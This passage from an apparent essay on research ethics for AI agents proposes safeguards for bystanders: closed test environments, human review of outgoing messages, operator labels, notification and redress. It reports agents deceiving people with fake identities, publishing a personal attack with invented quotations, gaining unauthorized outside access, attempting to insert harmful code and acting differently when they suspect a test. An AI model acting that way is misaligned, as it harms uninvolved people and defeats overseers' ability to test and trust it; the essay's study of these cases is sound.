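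A board could let the agent suggest whom to invite and draft the questions, while a person sends the invitations using wording the board has approved. A person should also answer questions about consent, because an agent with a recruitment target has a reason to make the study sound safer than it is. If the agent has already collected answers without review, the team should set them aside and report what happened before analyzing them, so that it doesn't benefit from the mistake.

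MJ Rathbun's activity came close to this kind of research. Its operator had told it to blog about its work and document its "engagement on GitHub", the site where programmers share code, so it was publishing notes on its dealings with people who had not agreed to take part in anything.

### What could protect bystanders

A closed test environment gives the best protection, because it works even if nobody can predict whom the agent would contact. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber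 tests. Testers now have to justify it each time.

Before each run, an engineer should check that a closed test environment really is closed by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed the testers had no reason to think it could hurt anybody.

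Requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would have helped in only one of the two main cases. AISI's model used fake identities to make its code appear to have other people's support, and honest labels would have removed most of that pressure. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but he didn't have the name of a person who could stop it. A useful label should therefore identify the operator and give a working contact address. The team should also create the accounts itself and block the agent from opening others, since an agent that will deceive people won't reliably label itself.

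Samia Hurst, the Geneva bioethicist, recommended getting the community's permission as the remedy for Reddit. This suits an agent that stays in one place. Matplotlib's maintainers had reserved the task for people, and an operator who asked them would have learned this before the agent wrote any code. But maintainers who welcomed AI contributions would not have been agreeing to personal attacks, and their permission would not apply to the next project the agent visited.

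Notification comes too late to prevent harm, but it lets people check their systems, correct the record or complain. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on August 4, a week after discovering the incident. The two organizations then removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. A research team should therefore log every outside contact as it happens, with an address where possible, so that it can notify people within hours.

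Redress means repairing the harm a study causes. For Shambaugh this might have included taking down the attack, publishing a correction under the operator's real name and paying for the time he lost. The Common Rule doesn't require compensation even for participants. For studies involving more than minimal risk, it requires only that the consent form explain whether compensation is available, and bystanders never see that form. A board could ask for a named contact, a promise to remove false material within a day and, for riskier agents, money set aside for claims. Redress can't replace prevention, because none of these measures would have undone the publication of invented quotations in Ars Technica.

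### What closed tests miss

The main objection to closed tests is that AI systems may behave differently among real people, and there is good evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also think a newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, may have attacked less partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sealed environment, and the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

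This objection weakens good results more than bad ones. A model may behave well only because it noticed the test. But if a model attacks a simulated person, its statement that the person was simulated is a weak reason to dismiss the result, because Mythos 5 said the same of real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem. Closed tests can still give a useful warning. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

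A board also needs to ask how many closed runs the team has completed. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. If it did so at the same rate in a closed pilot, the team would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem at least once in ten independent runs. The attempt to insert harmful code occurred in only one of the 43 runs, and at that rate the team would need 128 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

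Simulated people also do not reliably show how a community of volunteers will react to an agent, or how the agent will respond to their anger. To study this, researchers could build a private copy of a software project and recruit programmers to maintain it. The programmers would know that some contributors were AI agents, but not which ones. The agent would then deal with real people, who would be participants with the right to be informed and to leave. Telling them about the AI agents would reduce realism less than it would on Reddit, because matplotlib's maintainers were already suspicious of AI contributors.

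If the study still needs the open internet, the team can limit the agent to a few approved sites and have a person review every message before it goes out. Reviewing 50 messages a day at a minute each would take less than an hour. The reviewer should check whether the message makes a claim about a real person or misrepresents its sender, as many of the Zurich comments did. MJ Rathbun's attack would have failed that check, but the agent's operator had told it not to ask for approval.
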